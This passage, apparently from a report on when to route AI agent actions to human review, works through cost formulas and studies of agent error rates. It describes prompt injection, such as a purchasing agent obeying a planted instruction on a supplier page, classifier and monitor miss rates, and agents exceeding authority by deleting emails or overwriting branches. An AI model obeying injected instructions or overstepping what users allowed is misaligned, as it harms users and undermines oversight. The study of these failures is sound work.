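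The paper also reports a small test of two Qwen coding models on 257 programming tasks. The junior model solved 62.3% alone and the senior 80.9%. Handing tasks over partway through gave a 74.7% success rate and generated slightly less text than the junior working alone, because the junior stopped unpromising attempts early. Deciding only after the junior had finished gave nearly the same success rate but generated 41% more text than the junior alone. The test used one constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the more elaborate waiting rule helps in practice.

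### When errors spread

An unchecked mistake can also cause further mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival. The agent then places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review.

Their model asks what share of actions, *a*, an agent should take without review. Let *h* be the expected harm of one unreviewed action when errors don't spread, which is *pL* in the basic rule. A number *β* sets how much the harm grows as more of the work goes unreviewed. The average cost per action is:

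*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

If *β* is zero, the cost changes in a straight line as *a* rises, so the best choice is all or nothing, as in the basic rule. If *β* is positive, the cost curves upwards and the lowest point can lie in between, at:

*a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*)

If the result is above 1, the company should review nothing. When *h* is greater than *c*, as it is for supplier payments, the company should still review everything.

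For refunds, *h* is $0.80 and *c* is $3. If *β* is 3, the average cost is $3.00 per refund when people review everything and $3.20 when they review nothing. The best policy is to review 54% of refunds, which lowers the average to about $2.50. If *β* is 1.5, the best share to review falls to 8%, and the saving over reviewing nothing is less than a cent per refund. If *β* is below about 1.4, the company should review none. The case for partial review therefore depends heavily on *β*, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated it.

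A small amount of review can help when a fault repeats. If a broken price list affects every refund and people check one refund in 12 at random, they will on average first see the fault at about the twelfth refund. Doubling the number of checks brings that forward only to about the sixth, so the first few checks help the most.

There is some evidence that agents' errors come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that knowing about earlier errors improved forecasts of later ones, both in records of coding sessions and in 950 runs of a benchmark with multi-step tasks. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions were provisional.

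Errors can cluster because a task is hard, even if none of them causes the next, and catching the first would then prevent none of the rest. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment that gives more direct evidence that errors spread. Planting errors in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate, except in the versions tested that reason before they answer. Their own model assumes that checking slows the spread. In its simulations, switching between human and AI control worked better than keeping either in charge throughout.

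Even if errors only cluster, a recent one is a reason to check more. Suppose that finding one wrong refund raises the chance that the next is wrong from 2% to 8%. That is above the 7.5% threshold, so refunds should go to a person until the estimate falls again. CASEL's risk budget instead tightened as estimated risk accumulated, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

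## Putting harm and review time on one cost scale

The $2,000 loss from a wrong supplier payment and the $3 cost of a check each combine several smaller costs. Some, such as wages and unrecovered money, come from the company's accounts. Others, such as a customer's lost privacy, have no market price, so someone has to choose a figure or find a way to decide without one.

### What a wrong supplier payment costs

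Suppose a wrong supplier payment sends $5,000 astray on average, and the company gets the money back 70% of the time. The loss might then break down like this:

| Part of *L* | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money not recovered | 30% of $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Clean-up labour | 6 hours at $40 | $240 |
| Compensation to the unpaid supplier | late fees | $60 |
| Legal exposure | 2% chance of a $5,000 dispute | $100 |
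| Lost business | 1% chance of losing trade terms worth $5,000 | $50 |
| Harm to outsiders | the supplier's own trouble, beyond its compensation | $50 |
| Total | | $2,000 |

Paying the right supplier afterwards isn't part of the loss, because the company owed that money anyway.

The recovery rate matters most. If the company recovered the money 90% of the time, *L* would fall to $1,000 and the review threshold would double to 0.3%. At 30%, *L* would be $4,000 and the threshold 0.075%. A regular supplier that receives the same payment twice will usually return the second one, but a stranger paid by mistake may empty the account within a day. If the company has enough records, it should estimate *L* separately for duplicate payments and payments to strangers.

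The total also depends on whose losses count. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, treats an accidental overpayment as a transfer, because the payer loses what the recipient gains. Society loses only the cost of sorting it out. On that view, a wrong supplier payment costs at most $500, the threshold is at least 0.6%, and the average payment should go through unchecked. A company has little reason to count its own losses this way. A public body has to consider both views, because overpayments still make a programme less affordable. HM Treasury does, however, treat stolen money as a real loss, and it tells officials to assume fraud if they are at all unsure of the cause.

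Companies are more likely to make the opposite mistake and leave out harm to other people. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the company's accounts will show the cost of the apology and perhaps a fine, but not what the customer went through.

### What a check costs

The cost of a reviewer's time should include everything the employer pays for it. HM Treasury counts pension costs, national insurance, allowances and benefits as well as salary. If a reviewer costs the company $40 an hour on this basis, a three-minute check costs $2.

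Interruptions are a separate cost. The cost formula in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) has one term for time, including oversight, and another for switching between applications and dealing with notifications. If the reviewer needs a minute to get back to other work, that adds $0.67. Checking 20 payments in one sitting would cut this to about three cents per payment, but the payments would wait longer.

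The last part of *c* is the cost of waiting. An idle agent costs almost nothing, so this cost comes mainly from the work that the wait holds up. If one check in 60 makes the company miss a $20 discount for early payment, the delay adds $0.33 per check on average and brings *c* to $3. Delays grow when requests queue for the same reviewer. They can cost far more with a coding agent, since a prompt that appears just after the developer has gone home can waste a whole night.

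Anthropic found that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, which gives a rough idea of how much time prompts take. If removing prompts caused this increase, they were using up a fifth of developers' working time, or 96 minutes of an eight-hour day. That is about one minute per prompt for a developer who gets 100 a day, and nearly four minutes for one who gets 25.

These are probably overestimates, because Anthropic doesn't say it assigned developers to auto mode at random. If differences between the developers explain half of the gap, the estimate at 100 prompts a day falls to about half a minute per prompt. Pull requests also vary in size, so 25% more pull requests may not mean 25% more work. In August 2026, auto mode became the default on some plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would give a better estimate,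 because most people in the first group didn't choose the change.

A small error in *c* can matter more than a large one in *L*. The average supplier payment has an expected loss of $10, so checking it isn't worthwhile if the check costs more than $10, which is the cost of 15 minutes of the reviewer's time. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) assume that a review costs from $20, for customers whose agents mostly look things up, to $220, for financial operations. Their reviews cover a whole run of an agent instead of a single payment, so they should cost more, but if checking a payment also cost $20, the company would let the average one through unchecked. The company can estimate its own cost by timing a few dozen reviews.

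### Pricing a risk of death

Governments have priced risks to life for decades because they have to decide how much to spend on safer roads and railways. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The value of a statistical life adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. HM Treasury calls its equivalent the value of a prevented fatality. It stresses that this is not the value of a life and that officials shouldn't use it in emergencies or rescues.

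British figures have been much lower. Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, gives £1.14 million in 2000 prices for road and rail projects. *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society* (Francis, 2018), a reader's letter to a transport magazine, puts the 2018 figure for preventing a fatal accident at about £2 million. The American value for that year was $10.5 million, roughly four times as much. The Department for Transport publishes the current UK value in its *TAG data book*.

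Suppose a wrong payment leaves the company's fire alarm contractor unpaid, the contractor cancels a service visit, and this creates a one-in-100,000 chance that someone dies. At the American value, that adds $142 to *L* and lowers the threshold from 0.15% to 0.14%. A one-in-1,000 chance would add $14,200 and lower the threshold to about 0.02%. The company can look up the value of a statistical life, but it would have to guess the chance of a death, and that guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

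In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). Good Morning America reported that the EPA will still quantify emissions and says it will still consider lives saved.

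The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) accepts that the EPA used to exaggerate these benefits, but argues that removing them altogether is not the solution. HM Treasury similarly notes that leaving deaths out of an appraisal in effect values safety at zero. Using a range of values is a better way to avoid false precision. If the true value of a statistical life were anywhere from half to twice $14.2 million, *L* for the fire-alarm payment would be between $2,071 and $2,284, and the company would make the same decision across that range.

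### Objections to a single scale

Some people object that certain harms can't be measured in money. Someone who won't sell a friend's secret at any price isn't just waiting for a high enough offer, and a company that weighs customers' privacy against reviewers' time may have misunderstood what privacy is.

If a company states the price it puts on a leak, other people can challenge it, and the company can notice if it values the same leak at $50 in one department and $5,000 in another. This is a better argument for stating the price than the usual one, which is that the company's review threshold already implies a price. The company does accept a few leaks in return for cheaper operations when it lets some messages go out unread. But the implied price only describes what the company did, and even a company that had never thought about privacy would have one.

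Forbidding an action avoids the need to put a price on its harm. Claude Code's auto mode has what Anthropic calls hard denies, for steps such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. The classifier never approves these, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a ban causes little disruption when people seldom have a good reason for the action, but it wouldn't work for supplier payments, nearly all of which the company needs to make. HM Treasury says defence appraisals typically compare the costs of different ways to reach an objective, without pricing the objective itself. Setting a reliability target for an agent avoids pricing the objective in much the same way.

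Another objection is that prices based on willingness to pay can put a low cost on danger to poor people, because people with more money will pay more to avoid a risk. Official values avoid some of this problem by applying one average to everyone. But an agency that uses one average for adults must still decide how to value children's lives. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew a 2024 policy that valued them at twice the adult figure, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

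A total can also obscure the fact that one group gains at another's expense. When the company lets refunds through unchecked, it saves the cost of review, but some customers are refunded too little. The company could give extra weight to poorer customers' losses. Counting them double would raise *L* for their refunds from $40 to $80 and lower the threshold from 7.5% to 3.75%.

The US government introduced weights of this kind in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations. Viscusi, an economist on the panel that reviewed the draft, called them its most problematic part because they would change the purpose of cost-benefit analysis. The government rescinded the revision in January 2025, as Robinson discusses in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. HM Treasury's summary table for appraisals takes a more modest approach. Next to the total, it shows how the effects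 fall on different groups and which effects have no price. A company could do the same by adding one column.

### How large the harm would have to be

The company often doesn't need an exact value for *L*. It can use break-even analysis to find how large *L* must be to justify a check. Rearranging the basic rule gives *L* > *c*/*p*.

| Action | Break-even *L* | Estimated *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | $150 | $40 |
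| Supplier payment | $600 | $2,000 |
| Change of supplier bank details | $1,500 | $50,000 |

Checking would still be worthwhile even if the estimate for bank details were 33 times too high, so there is little point in refining it. The estimate for supplier payments has less room for error, and a recovery rate of 98% or more would reduce it to $600 or less.

The method is most useful when part of the harm has no price. Suppose the agent also emails order confirmations, and one in 1,000 goes to the wrong customer. Each mistake costs the company $60 in staff time, apology credits and lost business. A check costs $3, so reviewing every email breaks even at a loss of $3,000 per mistake. Review is therefore worthwhile only if the breach of privacy is worth at least $2,940. Few people would value it that highly for an order of garden tools, but many might for a pregnancy test. The company can therefore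 review confirmations for sensitive products and send the rest without settling on a price for privacy.

The same calculation can cover lost trust, provided the company doesn't count it twice. *L* already includes the business lost when customers leave after a mistake, so the only addition is the effect on people who just hear about the mistake. That effect is near zero for most errors but could be very large for one that reaches the news.

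Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents break-even analysis as one way to consider benefits that nobody can price alongside the numbers analysts have. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would use it to decide nearly all such cases, while the White House budget office has treated it as one piece of evidence among several. The budget office's more cautious approach seems right for AI agents because the break-even figure depends on *p*, which may be as uncertain as the harm. If the true error rate for emails were one in 10,000, the break-even loss would be $30,000.

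### Severity scales

A company can also grade harms without pricing them. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 to compare auto mode with manual approval. A 0 is a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A model graded coding sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action, to separate harm that users requested from harm they didn't.

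Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't give the rate of serious harm in ordinary use, and the comparison would be misleading if the pipeline flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

Grades are useful for counting serious cases but can't replace *L* in the formula. Suppose deleted rows cost a company $20,000 and are graded 7, while leaked source code costs it $20 million and is graded 10. Multiplying probability by grade, a 2% chance of the deletion scores 0.14 and a 1% chance of the leak scores 0.10, so the deletion looks more urgent. But the deletion's expected loss is $400, and the leak's is $200,000. CASEL's consequence scores, which run from 0 to 1, have the same weakness unless they rise in proportion to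 the actual loss. The company could instead assign a dollar figure to each point on the scale. It would need only about ten figures, and staff could grade new kinds of action by comparing them with familiar ones.

### Gross disproportion in safety law

UK safety law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which means they can reject a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A company could skip a $12 check that prevents $10 of expected harm under Hand's negligence test, but probably not under the UK test.

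If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at *g* times the benefit, the review threshold is *c*/(*gL*). The law doesn't set a value for *g*. In the fire-alarm example, applying a factor of 10 to the risk of death, but not to the money, would raise *L* to $3,420 and lower the threshold to about 0.09%. The factor makes sense for harm to people, because they didn't agree to the risk and death can't be undone. It is hard to justify for refunds, where a factor of four would have the company spend $21,000 on checks to prevent $5,600 of losses.

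Even Britain's rail industry, which has long experience of the test, finds it hard to apply. In a 2025 review, the rail regulator, ORR, found that companies were inconsistent in judging what was reasonably practicable. A year later, ORR reported that the industry's safety body had launched a training course and updated its cost-benefit guidance and software.

### Pricing agents for insurance

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has to put a price on the harm. Xu and colleagues propose trace-economic underwriting, which estimates the likely claim from a trace, the log of what the agent did during a run. Software sorts each step into a type, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores the step on how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the run it happened, and how clearly someone could tell from the log that the agent caused any damage.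 The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so a step that only reads data scores zero.

The scores are combined into a probability of loss, *p*, and the customer's business determines the likely size of the loss, *S*. The expected claim is:

*p* × *v* × (1 − *r*) × average of min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

*D* is the deductible, *C* is the most the insurer will pay, *r* is the share the customer keeps, and *v* is a discount for weak evidence that the agent was to blame. Suppose every wrong change of bank details costs the company $50,000, and its policy has a $5,000 deductible, a $40,000 limit and a 10% retained share. With *v* at 0.9, the insurer pays an average of $32,400 for each wrong change. If 0.2% of changes are wrong, the insurer's expected payment is about $65 per change, out of a total expected loss of $100.

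Under this method, the insurer should require a review only if it prevents claims worth more than the review costs. The basic rule counts losses instead of claims, so the two can give different answers. If every wrong supplier payment lost $2,000, no loss would exceed the $5,000 deductible, and the insurer would gain nothing from reviews, even though each one saves the company $7 on average. The method also leaves out harm to outsiders unless they can make a claim.

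In one worked case, a coding agent repairs date-handling code and then updates a live customer database. Six of its ten steps only read files. The estimated chance of a loss stays at about 6% or lower until the agent tries to update the live database without a trial run, then jumps to 22.6%. It ends at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The insurance premium would be $12,324, nearly twice as much, mainly because the insurer adds a charge for unusually bad outcomes.

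In this case the system intervenes if the chance of a loss exceeds 15% and the step is hard to reverse. That limit is far too high by the paper's own cost test. Xu and colleagues assume a review costs $80 for coding customers. With $29,200 at stake and a perfect reviewer, a review is worth its cost when the chance of a loss is above about 0.3%. A 15% limit would be right only if a review cost nearly $4,400.

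They also tested the cost rule on 1,000 real coding-agent runs, using estimated losses. The table shows the average loss in the worst 5% of runs.

| Policy | Runs reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on every dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow a panel of AI models | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Intervene when the avoided claim exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

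The cost rule lowered the worst losses by 72% compared with no intervention. More accurate premiums alone didn't lower them, because insurance only changes who pays.

The ranking of the policies is more believable than the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims to work from, so they based loss sizes on public incidents and assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent. Experts who audited 300 of the runs accepted 295 of the labels unchanged, but they fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The risk scores were also weak predictors of failure. A failed run was scored as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

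## Estimating how likely an action is to be wrong

The loss from a wrong supplier payment and the cost of checking a payment vary little between payments, but the error probability, *p*, can be very different for two payments that look alike. The company has to estimate *p* for each payment before it knows whether that payment was wrong.

### What the probability refers to

An approval gate needs an estimate of *p*, the probability that a particular action is wrong, given the state the agent has reached and judged against what the user wanted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions but also deletes some promotional emails itself. She loses nothing important, but the deletions are wrong because she asked only for advice. In the expected-loss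 model, they count in full towards *p*, and their harmlessness is reflected in a low *L*.

Yan and colleagues got a different number with a narrower definition, which counted an action as an error if it was invalid or violated a necessary precondition. In 163 recorded coding sessions, they found 50 such errors, along with 111 false statements about the project or its environment. Under this definition, an unrequested deletion that ran smoothly might not count as an error. People also disagree about which actions are risky, so a company should write down its definition before it counts errors.

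The agent's state matters because a sensible-looking action can follow from a mistaken belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used a language model to trace the first error in each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague a question. It renamed its own account after him, sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. If the payment agent confuses two suppliers with similar names when matching an invoice, the resulting payment will look as routine as a correct one. Its *p* should reflect the doubtful match as well as the average *p* for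 payments.

The chance that an action is wrong also differs from the chance that the task fails. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 19.1% of the runs that completed their task included an action the user hadn't authorized. A company also can't calculate a task's chance of success by multiplying its steps' chances of success, because the steps' errors may be related. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. If both depend on the same coin toss, they succeed together half the time, but multiplying gives a quarter. For ten supplier payments with *p* at 0.5%, the chance that at least one is wrong is 4.9% if the errors are unrelated and 0.5% if all ten are right or wrong together. The expected loss is $100 either way, so the basic rule gives the same answer, but in the second case the company loses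 $20,000 at once if the payments are wrong.

### Where estimates come from

The simplest estimate is how often similar actions went wrong in the past. The company's 0.5% for supplier payments is one such estimate, and it treats every payment alike. Suppose 290 of the 2,900 payments each month go to new suppliers, and 4% of those are wrong. New suppliers then account for 11.6 of the 14.5 wrong payments in an average month, leaving 2.9 among the other 2,610, or 0.11%. Because that is below the 0.15% threshold, the company should let payments to established suppliers through without review. Each month it would save $7,830 in checks and lose $5,800 to errors, a gain of about $2,000.

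Past error frequencies are accurate only to the extent that the company knows about its errors. Customers who receive too large a refund seldom complain, so the company will underestimate *p* for refunds if it counts only complaints and does not also audit a random sample of refunds.

The agent can also state its own confidence, which takes almost no extra compute and can reflect the details of a case. Small models are bad at this without training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. The model's confidence was higher at a step from a successful run than at a step from a failed run in 46–58% of comparisons, depending on the test environment. Training on the outcomes of recorded runs raised this to 68–85%. But a formula that used only the step number and the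 length of the output outperformed the trained model in two of the three environments. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the stated confidence of four models didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Many methods estimate confidence only from the agent's final step. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words throughout the run, so uncertainty at an early step still affects the estimate.

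A separate model can also score the agent's actions. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The second sample is small because someone has to catch an agent attempting something dangerous in a real session. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

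In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

Some scoring models predict something easier than whether an action is wrong, such as whether a command will fail. The gate in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) makes the agent replan when a call looks likely to fail. It cut failed calls from 21% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 6% on another, but the share of tasks solved fell from 49% to 44% on the first and barely changed on the second. A payment to the wrong supplier can go through without a technical error, so a score trained on failed calls would be a poor estimate of *p* for payments.

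### Turning a score into a probability

Suppose the payment agent gives one of four error probabilities with each payment. To calibrate them, the company takes ten months of past payments that were not used to build the score, finds out which were wrong, and counts the errors at each value.

| Stated error probability | Payments | Wrong | Observed rate | Decision from stated value | Decision from observed rate |
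|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18,000 | 18 | 0.1% | carry out | carry out |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | carry out | review |
| 1% | 1,800 | 54 | 3% | review | review |
| 10% | 200 | 28 | 14% | review | review |

From then on, the company uses the observed rate instead of the stated one. The decision changes only in the second row, but that row covers 900 payments a month. Letting them through loses $9,000 a month on average, while checking them costs $2,700.

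If the score can take any value, the company can group similar scores and count the errors in each group. It can also fit a smooth curve to the results, as in Platt scaling. A curve needs fewer cases, but it may fit badly at the ends of the range, where a low threshold lies.

Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases. In the table it is only 0.33 percentage points, yet acting on the uncorrected scores wastes $6,300 a month. In a test where the agent acted live, Hathidara's training cut the error from 42 points to under 12, but 12 points is still 80 times the threshold for supplier payments.

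Good calibration isn't enough either. Lin and colleagues point out that a predictor that always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated. If the payment agent gave 0.5% for every payment, its estimates would be right on average but wouldn't help in choosing which payments to check.

A classifier's yes-or-no verdict also has to be converted into a probability, and the result depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then with the error rates Anthropic measured, a blocked action has about a 17% chance of being dangerous and a passed action has about a 0.02% chance. If one action in 100 is dangerous, those chances rise to 68% and 0.17%.

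### Why a 0.15% threshold is hard to check

The first row of the table has 18 errors in 18,000 payments. A true rate anywhere from 0.06% to 0.16% could plausibly produce that count, so even ten months of records aren't quite enough to show that the rate is below 0.15%.

If the company finds no errors in *n* actions, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. It needs 40 error-free refunds to show that *p* is below the 7.5% threshold for refunds, but 2,000 error-free payments to show that it is below the 0.15% threshold for payments. For changes of bank details, where the threshold is 0.006%, it would need 50,000 error-free changes, which would take about 42 years at 100 changes a month.

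Small estimation errors near the threshold cost little, though. If the true rate in the first row were 0.16%, letting a payment through unchecked would cost $3.20 on average, compared with $3 for a check. Large errors, such as treating a 0.5% chance of error as 0.1%, are expensive. The company doesn't need a precise estimate for changes to bank details because it reviews all of them.

### How language models decide when to escalate

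An agent that decides for itself when to ask has to estimate *p* and apply a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested these two abilities separately. Besides deriving the threshold formula, they prove that expected loss rises with any systematic bias in the agent's confidence. An agent that overstates its confidence by ten percentage points acts as if its threshold were ten points lower.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models scenarios from records of four kinds of human decision: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth set, made up of moral dilemmas, was a side test. Each model first predicted the human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. Most prompts included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with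 a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers varied this signal to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

The last column of the table converts each threshold into the loss that would justify it if a check cost $3.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied loss from a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $6 |
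| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $16 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $20 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family. These prompts didn't mention costs, so no threshold was correct, but the spread shows that a company can't rely on a model's default. None of the thresholds that can be converted comes near the 99.85% confidence that supplier payments require.

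DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the signal and comparing the model's escalation rate with its earlier behaviour. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Averages can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

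They then told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini had made the right choice 64.7% of the time. This rose to 75.8% when it was given this ratio, 73.2% with more reasoning and 87.1% with both. Qwen3.5-9B went from 62.0% to 78.8% with both, but either alone made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the signal and calculated the expected cost. It then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on the film data, which they had left out of training. Without the signal, it scored about 84% overall and only 48–68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. It had learned to apply the rule to a given *p* but not to estimate *p*, so it did the arithmetic correctly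 with a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

The experiments covered yes-or-no predictions, without tools or consequences, and most of the models are now old or small. Newer models still differ widely in how readily they ask. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user before finishing in 8.3% of runs, compared with 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Agents went beyond the user's authority in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not explain the whole difference. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

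### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task can be completed safely but includes a pressure that might lead the agent to take an unauthorized action. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations of model, effort level and harness ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3.

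The harness also affected the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another, so *p* describes the whole system, not just the model.

There is only weak evidence that agents are more careful when more is at stake, which would make *p* fall as *L* rises. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% compared with 17.6%).

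Other tests give similar figures for some models and much lower ones for others. *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorized transactions, occurred in simulated workplaces at a rate of 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The rates were 8.0% and 3.0% when the models had a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, as they do by default for users.

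Figures from monitored use are far lower. Anthropic reports one kind of overreach in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, in a document that covers its Mythos 5.1 model. A completion is a single model response, and a run can contain a hundred of them, so the rate per run could be much higher. The reported rate also excludes any cases the monitor missed.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, because the test designers look for situations that tempt agents. Suppose one ordinary task in 50 contains such a temptation, and agents never overstep in the rest. A 19.2% rate in the tests would then correspond to 0.38% in ordinary use. At one task in 500, the rate would be 0.04%. Those two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold for supplier payments, and the tests don't measure how common such temptations are.

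Small changes in a test can also change its result. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran Claude Code on paired versions of the same tasks. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of cases when they removed that statement.

OpenAI warns that several of its test rates don't represent normal use. To approximate normal use more closely, it simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Serious misbehaviour was rare, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulated workplaces without the confirmation policy, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 82% lower than Sol's. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast suggests that even the relative improvement between models depends on the tasks.

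Collections of incidents show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the number of actions that went right is unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), for example, catalogues 487 public records, including 92 safety failures with no attacker involved.

### When the probability changes

A model update can make the company's past error rate obsolete. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra without the confirmation policy, and from 7.4% to 4.3% with it. Suppose the company makes the same switch and its 0.5% error rate for supplier payments falls in proportion. Based on the results without the policy, the rate would fall to 0.09%, so the payments could go through unchecked. Based on the results with the policy, it would fall only to 0.29%, so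 they would still need review. The company should keep reviewing these payments until it has its own results for the new model.

Updating a model can also stop a score from predicting its errors. Before Hathidara trained the Qwen model, its average uncertainty about the next word predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. After training, that uncertainty predicted failure worse than guessing in two environments, because the model had become most certain of its words on steps that led to failure. A company that had calibrated the score on the old model would have trusted the wrong actions. Calibration sometimes carries over to new tasks, though. For example, the coding gate cut failed calls on its second benchmark without retraining.

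New tools and larger jobs create situations that earlier records don't cover. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting messages, apparently because the software lost the instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's memory.

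Hostile inputs are harder to allow for, because an attacker chooses when to strike and can try again. OpenAI reports that, on a set of 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, 15 attempts per scenario gave an estimated success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. Attackers can also adapt to the review policy. Once the company stops checking payments to established suppliers, a thief has more reason to take over an established supplier's email account. One extra wrong payment a month would raise the error rate for these payments from 0.11% to the review threshold of 0.15%.

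## Measuring what human reviewers catch

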